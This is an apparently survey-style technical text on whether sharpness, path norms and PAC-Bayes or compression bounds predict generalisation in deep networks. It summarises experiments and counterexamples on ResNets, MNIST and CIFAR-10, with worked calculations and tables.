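The learning rate explains part of this pattern. A higher learning rate led to lower adaptive sharpness in both types of network. When a ResNet learns from scratch, a high learning rate often improves test error as well, so flatter networks tend to be more accurate. When CLIP is fine-tuned, a high learning rate damages features that the model learned from far more data, so flatter networks tend to have higher error on unusual images. We would expect this reversal if the learning rate affects sharpness and error separately.

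Incomplete invariance may also contribute for transformers, because adaptive sharpness can change under the larger symmetries of attention layers. This cannot explain the mixed results for ResNets.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also showed that the right measure depends on the data, even in a very simple model. A diagonal linear network predicts $\sum_i u_iv_ix_i$, so each input has a single path with product $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and the loss is half the squared error. At an interpolating minimum, the second derivative is $v_i^2$ for the weight $u_i$ and $u_i^2$ for $v_i$. If we multiply the first by $|u_i/v_i|$ and the second by $|v_i/u_i|$, which makes the result rescaling-invariant, we get

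$$\tfrac12\sum_i\Big(v_i^2\,\Big|\frac{u_i}{v_i}\Big|+u_i^2\,\Big|\frac{v_i}{u_i}\Big|\Big)=\sum_i|\beta_i|$$

This average-case sharpness equals the l1 path norm. Adaptive sharpness weights by the squared weights instead, which gives $\sum_i\beta_i^2$, the square of the l2 path norm. Worst-case sharpness depends on the largest $|\beta_i|$.

The l1 norm is low for solutions that use few inputs, so it suits problems where only a few inputs matter. The largest $|\beta_i|$ is low for solutions that spread the weight evenly, so it suits problems where most inputs matter. In an experiment with 200 inputs, 10 per cent of which mattered, the average-case measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss across 200 trained networks. The worst-case measure could order networks in the opposite way to the average-case measure.

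### Small changes in training

A measure can also change when the test error does not. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, trained a 50-layer ResNet on between 100 and 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was about 0.1 and no longer moved in a single direction as they added data. When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude with more data. The test error barely changed between the three set-ups, and dividing the path norm by the margin did not fix this mismatch.

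In 2017, the path norm differed between networks trained on real and random labels, but this difference also depended on the learning rate. Zhang and Louis trained networks on 10,000 examples and corrupted a growing share of the labels. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.1, the path norm was close to zero and rose with corruption, as it should if it predicts generalisation error. With a learning rate of 0.001, it was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as corruption increased.

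To compare measures, they trained three architectures on two data sets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then calculated the typical ratio between a measure's values in two runs whose test errors were within one percentage point. A ratio of 1 means the measure was the same in both runs. The table gives this ratio for two of the six combinations of architecture and data set, converted from their logarithmic scores. Network-in-Network is the small convolutional design on which Jiang and colleagues based their models.

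| Measure | Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 | 1 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, noise in proportion to weights | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| PAC-Bayes measure, equal noise | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Size of the weights | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Path norm | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Product of spectral norms | 38 | about 10³³ |

The path norm was fairly stable in the small network and much less stable in the deep one. This may be one reason it did reasonably well in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, and suggests that its score there does not carry over to deeper architectures.

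Stability is also not enough for a measure to predict generalisation. The number of weights is perfectly stable because it does not depend on training. The PAC-Bayes measure with equal noise gave nearly the same values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although their test errors differ widely.

Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond to the optimiser, since the optimiser affects which function the network learns. They object when a measure changes a lot while the test error and the predictions stay almost the same. They suggest an explanation by analogy with linear regression, where the same norm can level off or keep changing as the training set grows, depending on which solution the training method tends to find.

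In their most direct intervention, Zhang and Louis changed the weights but not the function. In a network that normalises the output of every hidden layer, multiplying the weights of those layers by c leaves the output unchanged and divides the gradients by c. If we also multiply the learning rate by c², each step grows in proportion to the weights, and the network learns exactly the same function. Zhang and Louis proved that any run with a fixed learning rate and weight decay therefore has a matching run with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay. The two runs compute the same function at every step, but the weights of one become far larger. When they did this on MNIST, the test error stayed at about 10 per cent while the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude.

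The path norm's invariance does not keep it fixed here, because no later layer's weights shrink to compensate. For batch normalisation, folding the normalisation into the weights before computing the path norm, as Jiang and colleagues did, corrects this. Folding divides the weights by the spread of each unit's inputs, which also grows by the factor c, so the growth cancels. The experiment is therefore a strong objection to path norms computed from the raw weights of normalised networks, but a weaker one to the path norm itself.

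### Relative flatness in convolutional networks

Some of the best recent results for flatness come from Taleghani and colleagues, who tested their version of relative flatness on the last layer of convolutional networks. In 84 runs, they fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. The rank correlation between their measure and the gap in loss was 0.76, so flatter networks usually had smaller gaps, but a straight-line fit explained only 34 per cent of the variation.

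The results were weaker for other architectures, with a rank correlation of 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for VGG-16. For VGG-16, a straight line explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Taleghani and colleagues take the positive sign in all three architectures as evidence of a general link, but the VGG-16 result shows almost no relation.

In their experiment with data augmentation, they trained 20 networks under each of four conditions, calculated the correlation within each group, and found the same pattern as Andriushchenko and colleagues.

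| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Gap | Flatness measure (lower is flatter) | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 0.265 | 2.51 | 0.58 |
| Crops and mirror images | 82.1% | 0.179 | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment (a learned mix of changes) | 82.2% | 0.178 | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup (blends of two images) | 80.6% | 0.194 | 5.04 | 0.73 |

Within each of the four groups, flatter networks had smaller generalisation gaps. But the networks trained without augmentation were the flattest overall and had by far the largest gap, so the measure was misleading for choosing between training methods. This may be because the measure depends on confidence, and augmentation tends to make networks less confident.

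Taleghani and colleagues also proposed stopping training when a measure of flatness settles. The measure did not settle in any of the 40 runs, so all of them continued to the limit of 100 epochs, while the usual rule, based on validation loss, stopped after 40 epochs on average. Accuracy was 81.6 per cent with the flatness rule and 79.7 per cent with the usual rule. The experiment therefore shows a benefit from longer training but provides little evidence about flatness as a stopping rule.

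Two other proposals report positive results. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures sharpness by an entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues and reports a closer correlation with the generalisation gap than other sharpness measures. However, the comparison sets the entropy's adjustable parameter to the value that gives the highest correlation, which makes the measure look better than it would with a value fixed in advance. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* reports that its measure tracks generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 across optimisers, batch sizes and learning rates, but the estimate used in the experiments is not exactly invariant.

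### Sharpness and complexity together

The PAC-Bayes bounds contain both sharpness and the size of the weights, so perhaps neither should predict generalisation well on its own. Jiang and colleagues had found little benefit from combining the two, since removing the norm from their measures made no significant difference. Cheng and colleagues suspected that the fixed formulas used to combine them were the reason, so they tested pairs of measures without such a formula. They predicted that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another would have the smaller generalisation gap, and counted how often this was false. Random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The test ignores pairs of networks where one has lower sharpness and the other has lower complexity.

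They combined four measures of sharpness, all of which perturb the weights in proportion to their size, with four measures of complexity: the size of the weights, the l2 path norm, the product of spectral norms and a "function norm". The function norm is the overall size of the network's output scores on a fixed set of inputs. Suitable pairs explained the generalisation gap well across many architectures, optimisers and data sets, though not in all cases.

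Sharpness often predicted generalisation much better when measured with larger perturbations, while the Hessian, which describes only tiny ones, could fail. This agrees with the success of relative worst-case sharpness in the earlier comparison, because that measure increases the perturbation until the training error reaches 10 per cent. Some of the best evidence for "flatness" is therefore about the effect of larger perturbations, not the curvature at the minimum.

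The function norm was more robust than the path norm and the other measures computed from weights. One reason may be that Cheng and colleagues measured the gap between training and test loss. If a network classifies every training example correctly with a large margin, doubling its scores hardly changes the training loss but roughly doubles the loss on confident mistakes in the test data. The function norm and the gap then rise together, even though the number of mistakes stays the same.

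### Optimisers and random seeds

Other 2026 results give less support to sharpness as a predictor. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) found that sharpness tracked the generalisation gap when the batch size varied, as in the early large-batch experiments, but not when the optimiser varied. In one comparison on a 20-layer ResNet, plain SGD had the smallest gap even though it reached the sharpest minima, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 960 to 1,097, compared with 158 to 202 for the alternatives.

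The same paper also reports 20 training runs of the ResNet that shared a batch size and differed only in random seed. Sharpness and the gap showed no correlation. With 20 runs, the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6, so it could easily have missed a weaker one. The 50 models in the BERT experiment also differed only in seed, and the correlations across them were close to zero. Changing a hyperparameter can affect both sharpness and test error, and so make them correlate. No hyperparameter changed in these two experiments, and the correlation disappeared.

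## How far are path-norm bounds from the errors seen in practice?

For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the most general path-norm bound is about 29 orders of magnitude too large to be useful. Gonon and colleagues calculated this from their own theorem, which limits the expected generalisation gap to

$$\frac{4BC}{\sqrt m}\times L\times\phi_1(w)$$

where $\phi_1(w)$ is the l1 path norm, L is √2 and C stands for the theorem's square root. They used 1,268,355 training images of 150,528 numbers each, none larger than B = 2.64 in absolute value. For ResNet-18, C is about 9.4 and the factor in front of L and the path norm is 0.088.

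Such networks typically have a training loss between 1 and 2 and a generalisation gap of similar size, so a useful bound has to be around 1, which requires a path norm of about 10 or less. The measured path norm is 1.3 × 10³⁰, which gives a bound of 1.6 × 10²⁹. By comparison, giving all 1,000 classes equal probability, without any training, results in a loss of 6.9.

| Network | Factor before L and the path norm | l1 path norm | l2 path norm | l4 path norm |
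|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.088 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 250 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet-34 | 0.11 | overflow | 110 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | overflow | 2.0 × 10⁸ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-101 | 0.19 | overflow | 2.9 × 10⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-152 | 0.23 | overflow | 8.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

"Overflow" means the calculation exceeded the largest number the 32-bit format can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The l2 path norm jumps between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, but depth may not be the only reason, because the three deepest networks also use a different type of building block and their weights come from a later release.

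The bound on the classification error is no better. It divides the path norm by the margin γ, but the largest training margins are only about 30. At γ = 30, the path-norm term is still about 8 × 10²⁷, and nearly every training image counts as a mistake because its margin is below γ.

A better proof would not close the gap. A sharper treatment of pooling lowers the factor from 0.088 to 0.060, and removing C altogether would tighten the bound by a factor of about nine. More data would not help much either, because bringing the bound down to 1 would take about 10⁵⁸ times as many images if the path norm stayed the same.

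### Pruning lowers the path norm

Good accuracy does not require a path norm of 10³⁰. Gonon and colleagues ran 19 rounds of the magnitude pruning and retraining described earlier on a ResNet-18, each time removing 20 per cent of the remaining weights in every convolutional layer and 10 per cent in the last layer.

The l1 path norm fell by between half an order and one order of magnitude per round, reaching about 10¹⁷ after the last round. The pruned network had higher test accuracy than the dense one for the first 11 rounds, after which about 9 per cent of its convolutional weights remained. After 19 rounds, with 1.4 per cent of those weights left, it was less accurate than the dense network but still far better than guessing.

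These figures come from a single run, and the final bound is still around 10¹⁶, but they show that much of the dense network's path norm contributes nothing to its accuracy. Gonon and colleagues leave open whether training with a path-norm penalty could produce an accurate network with an informative bound.

### Why the l2 path norm cannot take its place

ResNet-18 has an l2 path norm of only 250, but the theorem does not hold for the l2 path norm. As shown earlier, copying hidden units can make this norm as small as we like without changing the function.

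Substituting the l4 path norm into the bound would put ResNet-18's generalisation gap below 0.000001. Real gaps are hundreds of thousands of times larger, so the substitution does not give a valid bound. Substituting the l2 path norm gives about 31, which would be vacuous even if that substitution were valid.

The l1 path norm is at most the l2 path norm times the square root of the number of paths, but this inequality doesn't give a smaller bound. The two measured values imply that ResNet-18 has at least 2.7 × 10⁵⁵ paths, so multiplying its l2 path norm of 250 by the square root of the number of paths gives at least 1.3 × 10³⁰, the measured l1 path norm. Gonon and colleagues consider bounds based on the l2 path norm and related norms worth pursuing, but such a bound would need to use some further property of the network.

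### Where the looseness comes from

**All paths count as active.** The theorem allows for an input that activates every path at once, while a real image activates only some of them. If half the units in each of 17 ReLU layers were active, independently of one another, only one in 131,072 of the paths through all 17 layers would be active. That would account for about five of the 29 orders of magnitude. Gonon and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with the network's slopes on typical inputs.

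**The path norm sums absolute values, so paths that cancel still add to it.** The earlier two-path network max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs zero, so its expected generalisation gap is zero. Multiplying both output weights by 1,000 changes neither, but it raises the l1 path norm from 2 to 2,000. With the ResNet-18 factor, the bound would then be about 250.

The l2 path norm gives a rough idea of how much cancellation could matter in a large network. If every weight kept its size but had a random sign, the path products would typically add up to about the l2 path norm in magnitude, because the cross terms in the squared sum average to zero. For ResNet-18, that is 250 instead of 1.3 × 10³⁰. This estimate is not a bound, because the signs of trained weights are not random and it ignores weight sharing, but it suggests that cancellation could account for most of the excess.

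**The theorem does not use convolutional weight sharing.** The first layer of ResNet-18 applies the same 9,408 weights at 12,544 positions in the image. The theorem treats the resulting 118 million or so connections as if training could set each one separately, so it covers a much larger class of networks than training can reach.

**Max-pooling counts too many paths.** ResNets have only one max-pooling layer, so the overcounting described earlier costs at most a factor of nine.

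### Measuring from the initial weights

Much better numbers are possible for networks with one hidden layer. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, measure how far training has moved each hidden unit from its random starting point. For one output, their norm is

$$\sum_j|v_j|\,\|u_j-u_j^{(0)}\|_2$$

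where $u_j^{(0)}$ holds the initial incoming weights of unit j. This is the grouped path norm with the starting point subtracted. It helps because gradient descent often moves the hidden weights only a short distance. Their bound adds a separate term for the initial network and depends on the width only through a logarithm.

The usual proof rescales every unit to length 1, which doesn't work here because rescaling a unit would also shift its starting point. Lei and Xie instead group the units by how far they have moved from their starting points, using ranges that double in size, and bound the complexity of each group.

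Lei and Xie trained networks with up to 262,144 hidden units to tell ones from sevens in MNIST, and networks with up to 131,072 to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. The new norm was much smaller than the standard path norm, and they report bounds below 1 even for very wide networks. These bounds are vastly smaller than 10²⁹, but the tasks are far easier than ImageNet. Lei and Xie call any bound below 1 non-vacuous, but random guessing between two equally common classes gives an error of 0.5.

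The improvement also means losing rescaling invariance. Suppose the one-unit network starts at u = 0.9 and ends at (1, 1), so the new norm is 0.1. Rescaling the trained weights to (10, 0.1) raises the new norm to 0.91, while the ordinary path norm stays at 1.

Norm-based bounds remain loose for deep networks. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) computed Bartlett and colleagues' spectral bound after training and obtained a value of 12,557. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) concludes that norm-based bounds are generally vacuous, and that some cannot be computed because they contain unknown constants.

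### Bounds that grow with more data

A large bound might still be informative if, with more training data, it fell at the same rate as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that some bounds rise instead. They trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one example per step, until 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples $m$ grew, the test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$, but two bounds based on spectral norms and distance from initialisation rose like $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, 16 times as much data would cut the test error to about a third and make the bounds 6.6 times as large.

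The result depends on the set-up. With 32 examples per step, the bounds fell like $m^{-0.23}$, still more slowly than the test error. With one hidden layer of 50,000 units, the bounds hardly changed. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports no strong evidence for one possible explanation, that the network's scores have spikes around the training examples, which would make training margins misleading.

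Nagarajan and Kolter did not measure path norms. Gonon and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on between 1/32 and 1/2 of their ImageNet training images and saw no clear trend in the l1 path norm. If the norm stays constant as the number of training images $m$ grows, the bound falls like $m^{-0.5}$, which is a reasonable rate. However, the norm did seem to change during training. Similarly, Zhang and Louis found that the path norm of a ResNet-50 trained with Adam on FashionMNIST kept rising after the network had fitted every training example.

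In the MNIST experiments, Nagarajan and Kolter also trained networks from the same starting point on two different samples. With larger samples, the final weights were further apart, yet all the networks on the straight line between them had the same test error. This is puzzling because a wide, flat basin is supposed to be a sign of good generalisation, but here it goes with larger distances, which make the bounds worse.

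### An example where uniform convergence fails

Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the gap between bounds and observed errors to the use of uniform convergence in the proofs. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between test and training error for every function in a class at once. The Rademacher bounds for the path norm are uniform convergence bounds. Shrinking the class can tighten such a bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which this does not help, even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces.

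Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights are then 2mu, and its noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

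On a new input, the signal contributes 4y to the output, and the noise contributes a random number of typical size 32√(m/D). With m = 10,000 training examples and D = ten million noise dimensions, that size is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one in 10,000 new inputs. On a training input, the weights also contain a copy of that input's noise, which adds 32y and brings the output to about 36y.

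Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input while keeping the labels changes the output to 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every input wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a small share δ of training sets, but if δ is at most a quarter, at least one original set remains along with its reversed version. The bound must then cover a classifier with almost no test error and 100 per cent error on the reversed set, so it must be close to 1.

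Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for any test error ε, if D is large enough relative to m. The generalisation gap is then at most ε, but every two-sided uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. They show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which flatness arguments usually rely on, are also nearly vacuous in this setting.

For ReLU networks, the evidence is experimental. Networks with 100,000 hidden units were trained to separate two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and their test error fell as the training set grew. Moving every training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives an equally likely data set, but the trained network misclassified every point in it. There is also a proof for an infinitely wide network, but with exponential activations and fixed hidden weights.

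### Which bounds escape

The argument applies only to two-sided bounds. In the example, the classifier has a high error on the reversed *training* set, but a one-sided bound limits only how far test error can exceed training error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, note that a valid one-sided bound exists whenever a method generalises well. Nagarajan and Kolter accept that their result does not cover one-sided bounds, but say that existing proofs are in effect two-sided.

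Zhou and colleagues also show how a bound can work for interpolating models. They study linear regression with noisy labels and a very large number of irrelevant inputs, where the interpolating solution with the smallest norm reaches the best possible error as the data grow. A two-sided bound over all solutions of that norm or less becomes infinite, but a bound over only those with zero training error can establish that the smallest-norm solution reaches the best possible error. In this problem, the bound needs both the low norm and the perfect fit. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) develops this restriction further.

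Another approach is to bound the error of a different predictor that behaves almost the same. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, construct a bit-string classifier that errs only on the opposites of its training examples. Uniform convergence fails for the same reason as before. They replace some bits of every training example with random ones and average over the resulting classifiers. The average makes about as few mistakes on new data but no longer depends on the exact training strings, so uniform convergence works. With 10,000 examples of 100 bits, randomising 30 bits gives a bound of about 0.00013 on the original classifier's generalisation gap.

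These replies show that uniform convergence can be useful, but they don't provide a bound for ordinary deep networks. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) observes that they need either a substitute predictor or a restricted problem. Margin bounds have a separate problem. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) describes a linear problem in which any bound that divides a constant by a power of the margin stays above a fixed value about half the time, even for solutions with nearly the largest possible margin.

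The argument also does not cover explicit limits on the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with weight decay, and Gonon and colleagues add that a limit on the path norm could exclude the classifiers in the counterexample. Real data may behave differently from the constructed examples. Nagarajan and Kolter recommend algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model changes when one training example changes.

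*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader limit that does not depend on uniform convergence. Two labelings of the inputs can agree on all the training examples but differ on many other inputs. The same training set and trained network can occur under both, so a bound computed from these alone has the same value, although the test errors differ. If a model class can fit any labels on d inputs and there are at most d/2 training examples, no such calculation can estimate the test error to within much less than 1/8 for every training method and data distribution.

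Gastpar and colleagues think that this result applies to path-norm and sharpness bounds, but acknowledge that others disagree. The bounds would still be valid, and they can still be tight in particular cases. Even a bound that takes the training algorithm into account cannot be tight for every distribution if the algorithm learns certain rich classes well. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and data distribution.

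## Can bounds that respect rescaling give useful numbers?

Accounting for rescaling roughly halves some PAC-Bayes bounds, bringing a few of them below 100 per cent. For large models, the bounds closest to the observed accuracy come from compression and use neither flatness measures nor path norms.

### Optimising a PAC-Bayes bound

The PAC-Bayes calculations so far mostly used the same amount of noise for every weight, even though some weights tolerate far more noise than others. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, used gradient descent to choose the noise for each weight. They trained ReLU networks in the usual way on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Then, starting from the trained weights, they minimised the bound itself over both the mean $w_i$ and the noise level $s_i$ of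 every weight. Langford and Caruana had tried a similar idea in 2001 on networks with two hidden units.

The prior is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, centred at the random initial weights $w^{(0)}$ instead of at zero. The divergence is then

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12\sum_i\left(\frac{s_i^2+(w_i-w_i^{(0)})^2}{\sigma^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma^2}{s_i^2}\right)$$

A weight that does not matter adds nothing to the sum if it is reset to its initial value and given noise of size σ, so the bound does not simply count parameters. For a network with 600 hidden units and 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, or about 0.01 per parameter.

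Dziugaite and Roy used a sharper form of the theorem to compute their final bound. It limits the divergence between two biased coins, one with the noisy network's training error as its probability of heads and the other with its true error. It improves on the square-root form most when the training error is close to zero. For the 600-unit network, it gives a bound of 16.1 per cent, compared with about 24.5 per cent from the square-root form.

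| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, trained network | Test error, noisy network | Divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
| 300, 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 1,200, 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 600, 600, 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
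| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | 135.2% |

The bound is five to six times the noisy network's test error, but well below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. It is vacuous for random labels, as it must be. The bound applies only to the noisy network, which makes about twice as many mistakes as the trained one. Doubling the width of a single hidden layer also raises the bound, even though the trained network's test error stays the same.

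Dziugaite and Roy tried the l1 path-norm bound on the same task. They first cut the spread of the initial weights from 0.04 to 0.0001, because the bound was vacuous at the usual spread. Even so, the path norm grew so quickly that the bound became vacuous within a fraction of the first epoch. A strong path-norm penalty kept the bound below 1, but the training error then settled at about 20 or 30 per cent.

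### Merging equivalent weights

Dziugaite and Roy already saw that symmetries inflate their bound. The divergence treats two weight settings as different even if they give the same function, and merging such settings can only lower it. If the prior treats a finite set of equivalent settings alike, merging them lowers the divergence by at most the logarithm of their number. There are 600! ways to order 600 hidden units, so accounting for permutations could lower the divergence by up to about 3,240. Dziugaite and Roy saw no practical way to calculate this reduction. They instead centred the prior at the random initial weights, which already single out one ordering.

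Rescaling produces infinitely many equivalent settings, so there is no such cap on the possible saving. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, remove this redundancy with a map ψ that takes the same value for all weight settings related by rescaling. Their ψ(w) consists of the path-lifting and the signs of the weights, which together determine the network's function. Let ψQ be the distribution of ψ(w) when w is drawn from Q, and define ψP in the same way. The PAC-Bayes theorem still holds if we replace KL(Q‖P) with KL(ψQ‖ψP), because its proof uses the weights only through the networks' losses, which can be computed from ψ(w).

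The new divergence is never larger than the old one, by the data-processing inequality. Applying the same map to draws from two distributions cannot make them easier to tell apart.

Unfortunately, KL(ψQ‖ψP) is hard to calculate even when P and Q are Gaussian. A path product multiplies several Gaussian weights, and such a product is not itself Gaussian. Different paths also share weights, so their products depend on each other and the divergence does not split into a sum over paths. Rouchouse and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on it. They rescale Q by one fixed factor per hidden unit and choose the factors that bring it closest to P. If λQ is the rescaled distribution, then

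$$\mathrm{KL}(\psi Q\,\|\,\psi P)\ \le\ \min_\lambda\ \mathrm{KL}(\lambda Q\,\|\,P)\ \le\ \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$$

The first inequality also shows why we may choose λ after training. The theorem already holds for the left-hand side, which does not contain λ. So the choice does not require a prior that depends on the data, even though rescaling Q by λ has the same effect on the divergence as rescaling P by 1/λ.

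One could also let the factors vary at random with the weights. This gives a value between the first two terms, but Rouchouse and colleagues know of no practical way to calculate it and leave open whether it always equals the first term.

### A worked example with one unit

For the network v max(0, ux), let the prior give both weights mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the noise levels are $s_u$ and $s_v$, rescaling Q by λ gives

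$$\mathrm{KL}(\lambda Q\,\|\,P)=\tfrac12\Big(\lambda^2\,\mathbb E[u^2]+\frac{\mathbb E[v^2]}{\lambda^2}\Big)-1-\ln(s_us_v)$$

The last term does not contain λ, because one noise level grows as the other shrinks. The minimum is at $\lambda^4=\mathbb E[v^2]/\mathbb E[u^2]$, where half the bracket equals $\sqrt{\mathbb E[u^2]\,\mathbb E[v^2]}$.

With mean (1, 1) and noise of 0.1 on both weights, the divergence is 4.6. Rescaling this whole distribution by 10 gives mean (10, 0.1), with noise of 1 on u and 0.01 on v. The noisy network still computes the same functions with the same probabilities, but the divergence rises to 54.1. The formula gives λ = 0.1, and rescaling by this factor returns the divergence to 4.6. For this small network we can also calculate the divergence after merging, which is about 3.2 in both cases. The best fixed factor therefore removes nearly all of the rescaled distribution's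 excess over 3.2, leaving about 1.4.

In larger networks the factors interact, but if we write each factor as $e^z$, the divergence from a Gaussian prior centred at zero is a strictly convex function of the z values and has a single minimum. Rouchouse and colleagues use an exact formula to update one unit's factor at a time, and prove that this converges to the minimum. In a layered network, they can update the factors in all the odd layers at once, then those in all the even layers.

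### What the rescaling gained

Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on fully connected MNIST networks with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and test accuracies of 95.8 to 98.1 per cent. They also tested a CIFAR-10 network with nine convolutional layers, 5.2 million parameters and a test accuracy of 86 per cent. Optimising the factors typically cut the divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, as we would expect if the bound is roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence. Some vacuous bounds fell below 1. The paper shows the individual bounds only in a plot.

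Halving a bound is a real gain, but some of it may come from compensating for a prior that is too wide rather than from correcting badly scaled weights. Take a hidden unit with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, whose weights all have magnitude 0.03 and noise with standard deviation 0.03. Under a prior with standard deviation 1, as in the MNIST experiments, the unit contributes about 2,390 to the divergence. The best rescaling lowers this to about 330 by widening the noise on the 784 input weights and narrowing it on the 10 output weights. A prior with standard deviation 0.042 gives about 275 without any rescaling, so in this example the rescaling mostly makes up for the wide prior. This objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where Rouchouse and colleagues also varied the width of the prior.

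The final bound can still depend on how the trained weights are scaled, because Rouchouse and colleagues add noise of equal size to all the trained weights and optimise the rescaling factors afterwards. Adding noise of 0.1 to both weights at (10, 0.1) gives a different random network from adding it at (1, 1). The optimised divergence is 5.0 at (10, 0.1) and 4.6 at (1, 1), and the expected sharpness is also higher at (10, 0.1), as before. The noise would have to scale with the weights to make the whole procedure invariant.

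The convergence theorem also does not cover a prior centred at the initial weights, which made a large difference for Dziugaite and Roy. Combining the two improvements would need a new argument.

### Why distance from initialisation is a smaller norm

Lei and Xie's bounds also use the initial weights, but they apply to the trained network without added noise. Their norm multiplies each hidden unit's outgoing weight by the distance its incoming weights have moved from their initial values.

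In a wide network, the standard version of this norm, which measures the incoming weights from zero, is large even before training. Under a common initialisation, each of the H hidden units has incoming weights of length about √2 and an outgoing weight of size about √(2/H). The standard norm is then about 1.6√H, or roughly 820 for 262,144 hidden units. For inputs of length 1 and 13,007 training examples, the norm at initialisation alone makes the standard bound on the gap about 29.

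The new norm starts at zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the Euclidean length of all the outgoing weights (about √2 here) times the total distance the hidden weights have moved. If that distance does not grow with the width, neither does this limit. The norm can also be far below the limit. In Lei and Xie's example, all outgoing weights are 1/√H and only one hidden unit's weights move, so the norm is √H times smaller than the limit, or 512 times smaller at the largest width.

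In Lei and Xie's experiments, described earlier, the new norm hardly changed with width, even with about 268 million hidden weights. Their bound was the only one compared that stayed below 1 throughout. They plot the bounds but don't give exact values.

These bounds apply to the gap between test and training loss, so bounding the test loss requires adding the training loss. Training was short, with at most 20 epochs on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, and stopped earlier if the training error fell below 0.1. Longer training could move the weights further and raise the bounds.

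### Compression bounds

A compression bound relies on a short description of the network. We fix a code in advance and give every network that takes C bits to write down a prior probability of $2^{-C}$. (The code must be one in which no description is the beginning of another, so that the probabilities add up to at most 1.) Putting all of Q's probability on the one compressed network makes the divergence C ln 2, and with probability at least 1 − δ

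$$\text{generalisation gap}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

This is the old idea of counting bits, stated as a theorem. Rescaling is not a problem here, because we can choose whichever scaling gives the network the shortest description. But the description has to be very short. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it can be at most about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes.

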